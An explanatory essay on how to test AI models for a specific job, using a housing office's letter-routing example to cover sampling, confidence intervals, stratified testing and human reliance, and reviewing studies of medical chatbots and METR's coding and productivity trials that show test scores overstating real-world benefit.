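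Summaries are awkward to mark, so a simpler example is routing letters. A clerk at the housing office sends each letter it receives to one of five teams: repairs, rents, allocations, neighbour disputes or emergencies. If a model did this instead, each letter it routed correctly would save a minute, and each one it routed wrongly would lose nine, because the wrong team would have to read it and pass it on. The reliance threshold is again 90%. The office tries the model on 100 old letters, and the model routes 92 correctly.

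### Letters like the ones that will arrive

The 92% was measured on those 100 letters, but the office wants to know about letters it hasn't yet received. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which describes a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which estimates performance on the wider population of similar questions.

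To estimate how well the model will handle the letters it receives, the office should draw its test letters at random from everything that arrived over a long period, such as the past year. If staff choose letters that come to mind or that scanned cleanly, they will leave out harder ones, such as photographed handwriting or an email that complains about damp and disputes a rent charge in the same sentence. The score will then probably be too high. Testing more letters chosen the same way will make the office more confident in the score without correcting the error.

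An office whose test set has the wrong proportions can often still use it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for the conditions they will work in, recommends sorting the test cases into classes, estimating how often each class will occur in use, and re-weighting the results to match. Suppose the 100 letters were 50 emails and 50 paper letters, and the model correctly routed 48 of the emails (96%) and 44 of the paper letters (88%). If only a fifth of the office's post is email, the expected success rate is 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 88% = 89.6%, just under the threshold.

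After re-weighting, fifty paper letters carry four-fifths of the weight, so the standard error is just over a fifth larger than it would be for 100 letters drawn in the right proportions. Re-weighting also can't correct for a kind of letter that the test set leaves out.

### Answers that competent people agree on

The test needs a correct destination for every letter. In old records, the team that finally dealt with a letter is a better guide than the team that first received it, because the first team may have been the wrong one. Better still, two experienced clerks could route each test letter independently and discuss any they disagree on.

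Errors in the answer key usually make a model look worse than it is. If the key is wrong for 5% of letters and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, a model that is right 92% of the time will match the key only about 87.5% of the time. The office would reject a model it should have used. Errors in the key can also make a model look better than it is if the people who wrote the key saw the model's suggestions first, because they may have accepted some of its mistakes.

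Some letters will have two defensible destinations, and the office should decide before the test whether to accept either one. If it drops such letters, the score covers only the clear ones, and the office still has to route the rest. When many cases have no agreed answer, this kind of test no longer measures a single success rate, and the office needs different methods.

### Enough letters

Chance alone could explain a score of 92 out of 100. A model that is right 88% of the time will do at least that well on about one set of 100 letters in seven. To show the range of success rates compatible with the result, statisticians calculate an interval. One good method is the Wilson interval, which runs between

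(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here a is the observed success rate, n is the number of letters, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. For 92 successes in 100 letters, the interval runs from 85.0% to 95.9%. The office would lose 50 minutes per hundred letters at the bottom of that range and gain about 60 near the top, so the test doesn't settle whether the model is good enough.

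The more familiar 95% interval is the measured success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged people who test language models to report intervals routinely and set out methods based on this kind of theory. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that tests need error bars but object to using this method on small tests. They simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates and found that, with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

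The problem is worst with very small tests and very high scores. If a model routes 20 letters out of 20 correctly, the familiar formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The choice of formula matters less for the 92 letters out of 100, because the familiar formula gives 87% to 97%, which still leaves the question open. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and the reasoning benchmark *CogniLoad* (2025) already reports Wilson intervals.

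The office can answer its question more directly with the Bayesian method. If every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test, a result of 92 right out of 100 means there is about a 69% chance that the true rate exceeds 90%. If the office had to choose today and cared only about the average result, it could reasonably use the model, though the expected gain would be small. If it can wait, it can test the model on more letters to find out whether that gain is real.

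How many more depends mostly on how far the model is from the threshold. Setting the lower Wilson limit equal to the threshold t and solving for n gives

n = z² × t(1 − t) / (a − t)²

At a threshold of 90%, the office would need about this many letters:

| Observed success rate | Letters needed for the lower limit to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 91% | 3,460 |
| 92% | 865 |
| 93% | 385 |
| 95% | 140 |
| 97% | 70 |

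A modest test can show that a model is comfortably above the threshold, but showing that a model is barely above it takes a large test. However, a wrong decision about a model that close to the threshold loses little per letter.

Even 865 letters may not be enough for a model whose true rate is 92%. By chance, it will score below 92% on about half of such tests, and the office would then fail to confirm that it is good enough. For a four-in-five chance of confirming it, the office needs about 1,670 letters. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes the general point that test size should account for the risks of accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. The office should also fix the number of letters in advance. If it tests in batches and stops the first time the lower limit passes 90%, it gives a substandard model several chances to pass.

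All these figures are calculated as if each letter were separate evidence. If the 100 letters came from 20 tenants who each wrote five times about the same problem, the model would tend to get all of a tenant's letters right or all of them wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same tenant, the 100 letters would give only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 78% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for this clustering also fails in small tests. The office can avoid the problem by taking one letter per tenant.

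#### When no failures turn up

For some jobs the office needs a failure rate far below 10%. If a model fails with probability f on each letter, it gets n letters in a row right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of f or more with 95% confidence, the office needs a run so long that such a model would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

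By this inequality, 299 letters without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%. If there is one failure, it takes 473 letters to show that the rate is below 1%. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the same inequality to screen out rules for accepting a model's answers when there are too few test cases to certify the rules.

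Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes far more test cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026) calculate that it takes about ten million cases to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

### Errors weighted by their cost

So far, every misrouted letter has lost the office nine minutes. Suppose that 2% of the letters report a danger, such as a smell of gas, and that sending one of these to the rents team does as much harm as losing 200 minutes. The reliance threshold for these urgent letters is then 200/201, or 99.5%.

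Suppose the model routes 92.5% of ordinary letters correctly but only 70% of urgent ones. Its overall success rate is 0.98 × 92.5 + 0.02 × 70 = 92.05%, which passes the 90% test. In a thousand letters, however, the 980 ordinary ones save the office 245 minutes and the 20 urgent ones lose it 1,186, leaving it nearly 16 hours worse off. The average number of minutes gained or lost per letter is a better metric for this job, because accuracy counts a gas leak sent to the rents team as no worse than a rent query sent to repairs.

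A random sample is poor at revealing this weakness. Of 870 letters chosen at random, only about 17 would be urgent. If the model got 12 of those right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on urgent letters would run from 47% to 87%.

#### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the cases into groups, called strata, and decides how many to draw from each. The office could test 520 ordinary letters and 350 urgent ones, the same total as before. It would have to search its files for the urgent ones, since it receives 350 of them in every 17,500 letters. Suppose it got these results:

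| | Ordinary | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all letters | 98% | 2% |
| Letters tested | 520 | 350 |
| Routed correctly | 481 (92.5%) | 245 (70%) |

The interval for urgent letters now runs from 65% to 75%, so the office can be sure that the model shouldn't route them. The estimate for all letters is slightly less precise than with a random sample, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.8.

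To get the overall success rate, the office must weight each stratum by its share of the post, which gives about 92%. Adding up the test results gives 726 right out of 870, or 83%, which describes only the test. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the researchers checked automated grading on a fixed number of items spread evenly across strata, to measure every kind of case about equally well. They likewise caution that the resulting statistics describe that sample and not average performance over the raw output.

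The best split depends on what the office wants to estimate. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, samples each stratum in proportion to its share of all cases times the standard deviation of its results. The rule would assign 30 of the 870 letters to the urgent group if the office only wanted the overall success rate, but about 360 if it wanted the average minutes gained or lost, because the standard deviation of minutes is 201 for urgent letters and ten for the others. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists several recent methods for sampling test cases unevenly when evaluating language models, including an approximate form of Neyman allocation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) applies similar reasoning to deciding which of a language model's grades people should check.

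Kim and colleagues show how much uneven sampling can reduce the testing needed when failures are rare and concentrated. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered around particular values. For one small OpenAI model, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. In one of these, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24.

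Their method starts by sampling all versions evenly, then repeatedly shifts the sampling toward values that go with failures. To keep the estimate fair, a failure on a version sampled ten times as often as it would be under even sampling counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than even sampling to reach the same precision, while for another model and problem the saving ranged from about four to 16 times. It also separated models that a normal test would not distinguish. On one problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

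The office can't copy this method directly, because it has no way to generate 100,000 letters with known destinations. All three models were also small, and Kim and colleagues excluded problems on which a model failed too rarely to study. But the clustering gives the office good reason to look for patterns in the eight letters the model misrouted, then test more letters of the same kind.

### Letters that nobody has used before

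People seldom get good results from a language model with the first instructions they write. They try a prompt, look at the mistakes and revise the prompt. If they use the test letters for this, the final score will overstate how well the model performs.

Suppose the office tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 88%. A single prompt has about a 14% chance of getting at least 92 of 100 letters right. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one prompt did so would be 78%. In practice the chance would be lower, because all the prompts are tested on the same letters, but the best score would still tend to be too high. If the office picked a prompt that scored 92%, it would report 92% accuracy but get 88% in use.

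To avoid this, the office can set some letters aside at the start, write the prompt using the others, and test it once on the letters it set aside. If the office then reads the failures and changes the prompt again, it needs new letters for the next test. An office that fine-tunes a model on its own files should also keep all of a tenant's letters together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test may include near copies of letters used in training.

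Private letters are less exposed to contamination than public benchmark questions, but publishing them as a test set would remove that advantage. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, experts in a field can contribute their own data sets and tasks, and NIST tests leading models on them and gives the contributors the comparative results. A group of housing offices could in principle get a shared test this way, although it wouldn't reflect any single office's mix of letters.

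### The same system as in use

The system that routes the letters consists of a particular version of a model, a prompt, settings, and perhaps a tool that looks up the tenant's record. The test score applies to that whole system. If the office tests the model on full letters but the live system passes it only the first page, the score doesn't measure how the live system performs. The office should therefore run the test through the live system and write down the version of every part.

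When any part of the system changes, the office should test again. It needs fewer letters if it runs the old and new systems on the same ones. Suppose it has 870 letters, and a new version of the model gets 28 wrong that the old one got right, and 12 right that the old one got wrong. The success rate has fallen by 1.8 percentage points. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the decline is probably real. If the office had tested each version on a separate sample of 870 letters, it could not have distinguished this decline from chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.7 points either way.

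### Results that reach the clerk

A valid test shows the office whether to use the model. A clerk who reviews the model's choices and can overrule them also needs to know when to do so, and a single overall score is little help with that.

Guo and colleagues divide the clerk's losses into those from relying on the model too often or too seldom and those from relying on it on the wrong occasions. Their method compares her results with three standards. Suppose her first choice differs from the model's on 100 letters, and one of the two is always right. The model is right on 48 of the 60 letters that have a single subject, but on only 12 of the 40 that raise two.

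1. The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies. Always following the model gets 60 letters right and always following the clerk gets 40, so the baseline is 60.
2. The rational benchmark is the best result anyone could expect after looking at each letter. Following the model on single-subject letters and the clerk on the rest gets 48 + 28 = 76 right.
3. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best result for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the clerk does. Suppose she follows it on 50 letters. The best choice would be 50 single-subject letters, which would get 70 right.

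She actually follows the model on 35 single-subject letters and 15 of the others, and gets about 55 letters right. She loses six letters by following the model too rarely (76 − 70) and 15 by choosing the wrong letters to follow it on (70 − 55). Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 16 letters, to compare experiments with different tasks.

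If the office tells her only that the model is right more often than she is, she might follow it on 60 letters instead of 50. With the same mixture of letters as before, she would get about 58 right, still fewer than if she had followed it on every letter. If the office tells her that the model is good with one subject and bad with two, she can get 76 right. The office should therefore break its results down by kinds of letter that a clerk can recognise, and show her those results while she is deciding.

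Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the advice somewhat too often, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the shortfall came from failing to tell good advice from bad (discrimination loss), although the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. In another experiment, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Making them commit to an answer before they saw the advice reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

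The third experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, seems to count against the argument for breaking results down. People who saw the model's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but a lower discrimination loss, even though a single accuracy figure doesn't show which reviews the model gets wrong. One possible reason is that people who knew the figure overruled the model only when they felt sure of themselves. Guo and colleagues also think the experiment was poorly suited to studying teamwork, because the model was so consistently better than the people that consulting them added almost nothing.

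The size of discrimination loss depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could do, which is hard to estimate when every review or question is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let this decision-maker learn from the same cases it was judged on, which sets the standard too high and exaggerates discrimination loss. They report that they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation.

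*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar result from an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. People overruled it on 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those cases its advice was correct. They made the appropriate choice about 64% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by never overruling it.

### Does feedback on the task improve reliance?

The clerk can learn from the outcomes of her own cases as well as from test results. Few experiments have tested this directly with language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how these models persuade people and found no study that had systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments come closest to a direct test.

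Students first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

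In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, 95% switched to the model's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. The second experiment, with 128 students, left out this feedback. The three figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how often students switched.

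Students felt unsure about those fifth questions. A third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also assigned feedback at random, which makes the comparison fairer. Some students discussed the questions, while others saw only a one-line hint from the AI. The table shows how often students ended up with the model's wrong answer.

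| | Model always right before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the model's record clearly affected what students did. Without feedback, neither difference was statistically significant.

The 67% matters as much as the 21%. Students who had seen the model answer correctly four times adopted its wrong answer far more often than students who had received no feedback, even though they had started out about 95% confident in the right one. Feedback brought their reliance closer to the model's record but didn't help them notice the exception. In Guo and colleagues' terms, feedback can reduce reliance loss without changing discrimination loss. The first experiment also suggests this, since students' accuracy on the fifth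 question was 51% before the discussion and 47% after it.

People can sometimes tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones without feedback. On the first question, which was always one they felt confident about, students in the first two experiments switched to the model's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, they also rated the always-right model as making fewer errors, although they followed it no more often than the others on the final question. An experienced clerk may likewise notice some misrouted letters without being told, at least among the kinds she knows well.

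These experiments exaggerate the contrast a clerk would face. A model in ordinary use is neither always right nor always wrong, and nobody has told it to defend a false answer. Even the difference between the always-right and half-right models in the first experiment was significant only for how far students' confidence moved, not for how often they switched (p = 0.086). A clerk would need hundreds of cases to distinguish 92% from 88% by experience.

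Experiments with other kinds of AI give mixed results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that showing people the outcomes reduced their prediction errors in one experiment, but the effect was smaller and not significant in a second (p = 0.37).

In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who got feedback revised their estimates on average only about half as far as they should have. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a new analysis of the same data, shows that people left their stated estimates unchanged in 67.3% of cases. When they did revise them, the revisions were on average about as large as Bayes' rule requires. People were more likely to revise after a surprising outcome.

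Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignored two-thirds of the evidence, because someone whose belief shifts from 70% to 71% may not bother to move a slider. Looking only at the cases where people moved it also leaves out the smallest changes, which makes the typical change look larger than it was. But if people do overlook most single outcomes, a periodic count of right and wrong answers should help the clerk more than a stream of individual results.

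No experiment described here gave people a language model's success rates for different kinds of case and then measured whether they relied on it more selectively. The argument for showing the clerk such a breakdown therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic above. The office could test it by giving a random half of its clerks the breakdown and the rest the overall figure, then comparing how often each group overrules the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

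## Why can a model pass a task-specific test and still disappoint in use?

Suppose a sound test shows that the housing office's letter-routing model is right 95% of the time. The results in use may still be worse, because this kind of test covers only what the model does with the letters it is given. It leaves out the people who use the model, and often some of what they need from it.

### Tests without users

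A medical chatbot can use only what the patient tells it, and the patient must then decide how to act on the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much goes wrong at these two points. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

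The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

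| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People did no better with the models than without them. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people with models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone had named a relevant condition 95% of the time, and a user who saw only that result would have expected a large benefit.

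The conversations show that the models' advantage was lost in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the right answer came up. At least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final response. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

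Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict these problems. The first used 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching questions while its users scored under 20%.

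The second replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little. On 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did. Across scenarios, their success was only weakly related to real people's success in choosing a course of action, and showed no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they don't support using simulated patients in place of human participants.

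The participants were healthy people acting out a written case, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a more recent finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. That was a structured test on written cases, so it doesn't measure what patients do with the advice.

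Newer models could plausibly reduce both losses by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. A test can check for this only if it starts before anyone has neatly written up the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Doctors already depend on such questions. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

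Including real users can be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 for all 1,298, although they also needed seven doctors to write the scenarios and the answer key. Trials closer to real care cost more but are feasible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) both report randomised trials of medical chatbots. If the housing office wanted a chatbot to take repair reports, it could ask a few dozen tenants to report a fault in their own words and then check whether the right engineer would have come.

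### Scorers that check part of the work

A test can also mislead when its scorer checks only some of what users need. Unlike the faulty SWE-bench tasks discussed earlier, where incorrect tests distorted scores, such a test may work as intended and still pass work that nobody would accept.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this problem in software. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent (a model that can run programs and edit files) based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had written automatic tests for each task, and the agent's code passed all of them 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed code changes to see whether a project could accept them without substantial extra work.

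None of the agent's 15 submissions was ready to merge. Of the four that passed the tests, one got the main function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the tasks. So the agent's work had some value, but much less than someone planning to use the code unchecked would expect from a pass.

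The sample was tiny, METR's own staff did the reviewing, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

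The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent, and a model's raw acceptance rate would make it look worse than it is. METR therefore divided each model's rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks has an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. At that rate, a programmer who expects a usable patch 60% of the time because a model scored 60% would get one about 30% of the time.

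The adjustment is itself uncertain, because it depends on only 47 patches. A 95% Wilson interval for the human rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so the 50% in the example could be anything from 43% to 63%. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. (Why competent reviewers disagree, and what to do about it, is a harder problem that arises whenever work has no single correct form.)

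METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The result applies to patches that people use without revision. It also matters when choosing between models, because GPT-5's code was noticeably worse than the Claude models' code, and a test that ignores quality does not show this difference.

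The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found that many of the improvements between successive Claude models were in code quality. It also found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

Data on finished software also suggest that output is an incomplete measure. Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. When developers used agents that write code alongside them, lines of code rose by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers attributed the difference to later stages of the work, which still depend on people.

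To remedy this, the people who have to accept the work can review a sample of the outputs that pass. Suppose the office's model also writes a one-line summary of each letter for the team that receives it. The model sends 92% of letters to the right team, which is above the office's threshold of 90%. The teams then read 60 of the correctly routed letters and find six with misleading summaries. If these letters waste as much time as misrouted ones, the success rate is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%. That is below the threshold, so the office should not use the system unchecked.

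Including some human-written patches in the review, as METR did, shows how strict the reviewers are. The main drawback of such reviews is the skilled time they take. If a maintainer needs 15 minutes per patch, reviewing the 265 that passed METR's automatic stage takes about 66 hours. Each new model needs a new review, whereas automatic tests are easy to repeat.

### Why experience may not correct the error

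When the students who argued with GPT-4.5 learned the correct answer after each question, they noticed when the model disappointed them and relied on it less. Much ordinary work gives no such feedback. For example, a programmer who finishes a task with AI in 70 minutes doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that compared developers' work with and without AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

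The developers forecast AI's effect before starting and estimated it again at the end. Experts in economics and machine learning also forecast it.

| | Effect of AI on time | Length of a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
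| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

AI had slowed the developers down, but months of use barely changed their opinion of it. They misjudged the difference AI made, even though they predicted how long tasks would take reasonably well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The rules allowed developers to work without AI on any task where they thought it wouldn't help. A developer who chose well and cared only about time should not have been slower on average. The slowdown therefore suggests over-reliance, though there are other possible explanations. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be worth a few extra minutes. Others said they used AI more than usual because they were in a trial, but they slowed down about as much as the rest.

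The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The setting also favoured people over AI, because the developers were experts on large, mature projects. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. They caution that AI may well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

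#### The follow-up trial

Another objection, probably correct, is that the tools have improved since early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too small. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for four of her ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 20% of her time overall,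 but if she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, it will measure no saving.

Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

#### Surveys in place of trials

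Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI, but they depend on people's own judgement, which proved very poor in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a data display that would once have taken days.

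METR gives reasons to doubt even the smaller gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of those contacted by email responded, which may also have skewed the sample towards enthusiasts.

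Estimates from late 2026 are just as far apart. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a November METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called the polls very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI. The two figures measure different things, since a company does not speed up as much as its employees do. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the public report, so outsiders can't check METR's estimate.

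Others infer the benefit of coding agents from the amount of code produced. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, which is uncertain. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

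So the first trial no longer shows that AI slows programmers down, but it remains good evidence that people can misjudge the effect after months of use. To avoid that error, a test has to compare similar work done with and without the model. In the first trial, about 490 hours of work at $150 an hour cost roughly $74,000. METR notes that such trials may get more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without it take relatively longer.

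The housing office could run a much cheaper version. For a month, it could assign each letter at random to the model or to a clerk and record the time spent on it, including corrections. Clerks probably wouldn't hold letters back, since they don't choose which ones arrive. But if they strongly preferred the model, the office would have the same difficulty as METR.

### Changes after the test

METR's trials also show how quickly a careful measurement can go out of date, since the slowdown of early 2025 had probably become a speedup within a year. Over the same period, many developers switched to agents that do longer tasks by themselves. Some told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit the AI, and some produced work of a different quality when they used it. An office that banned AI tools because of the 2025 result might have been wrong to keep the ban a year later.

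The way people check work can also change once they start using a model. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, with data up to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for more work nearly doubled, and 14% more of the staff took part in reviewing. The number of completed work items showed no statistically significant change. The study compares companies before and after they adopted agents, so other changes over the same period may explain some of these results.

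In that study, reviewers did more checking. Checking could also decline, which would make results worse even if the model stayed the same. Suppose the office's model misroutes 8% of letters and a clerk who checks its choices catches three-quarters of the mistakes, so 2% reach the wrong team. If months of mostly correct suggestions make her less attentive and she catches only a quarter, 6% will reach the wrong team, but a test of the model would show no change. To find the cause, the office could add a few deliberately misrouted letters to her pile and count how many she catches.

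The model may also change when its provider releases a new version. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a set of reporting guidelines for medical studies of language models, researchers should state the model's name, version and last date of training. They should also report any update to the model and its performance afterwards, as shown in the checklist in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026).

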